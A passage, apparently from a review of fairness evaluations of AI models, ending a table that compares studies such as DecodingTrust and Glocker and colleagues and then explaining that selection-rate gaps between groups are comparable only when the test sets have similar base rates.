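| *DECODINGTRUST*, base-rate gap of 100 points | How accurate are the models? | 73.0% and 85.5%, with no separate information about fairness |
| Glocker and colleagues, resampled | Can differences in age and disease frequency account for the racial gaps? | Largely for "no finding", but not for pleural effusion |
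| Peng and colleagues, matched | Does the model select men and women with similar predicted incomes equally often? | Yes, but almost by construction |

Selection-rate gaps from different studies are comparable only if the test sets have similar base rates. *DECODINGTRUST* reports a gap of 47 points for GPT-4, on a test set with a base-rate gap of 50 points. Li and colleagues report a gap of 26 points for GPT-4o-mini without examples, on a test set with a base-rate gap of about 20 points. On balanced test sets, the gaps were 21 points for GPT-4 and 14 for GPT-4o-mini, and that difference could be due to chance because the *DECODINGTRUST* test set had only 200 people.
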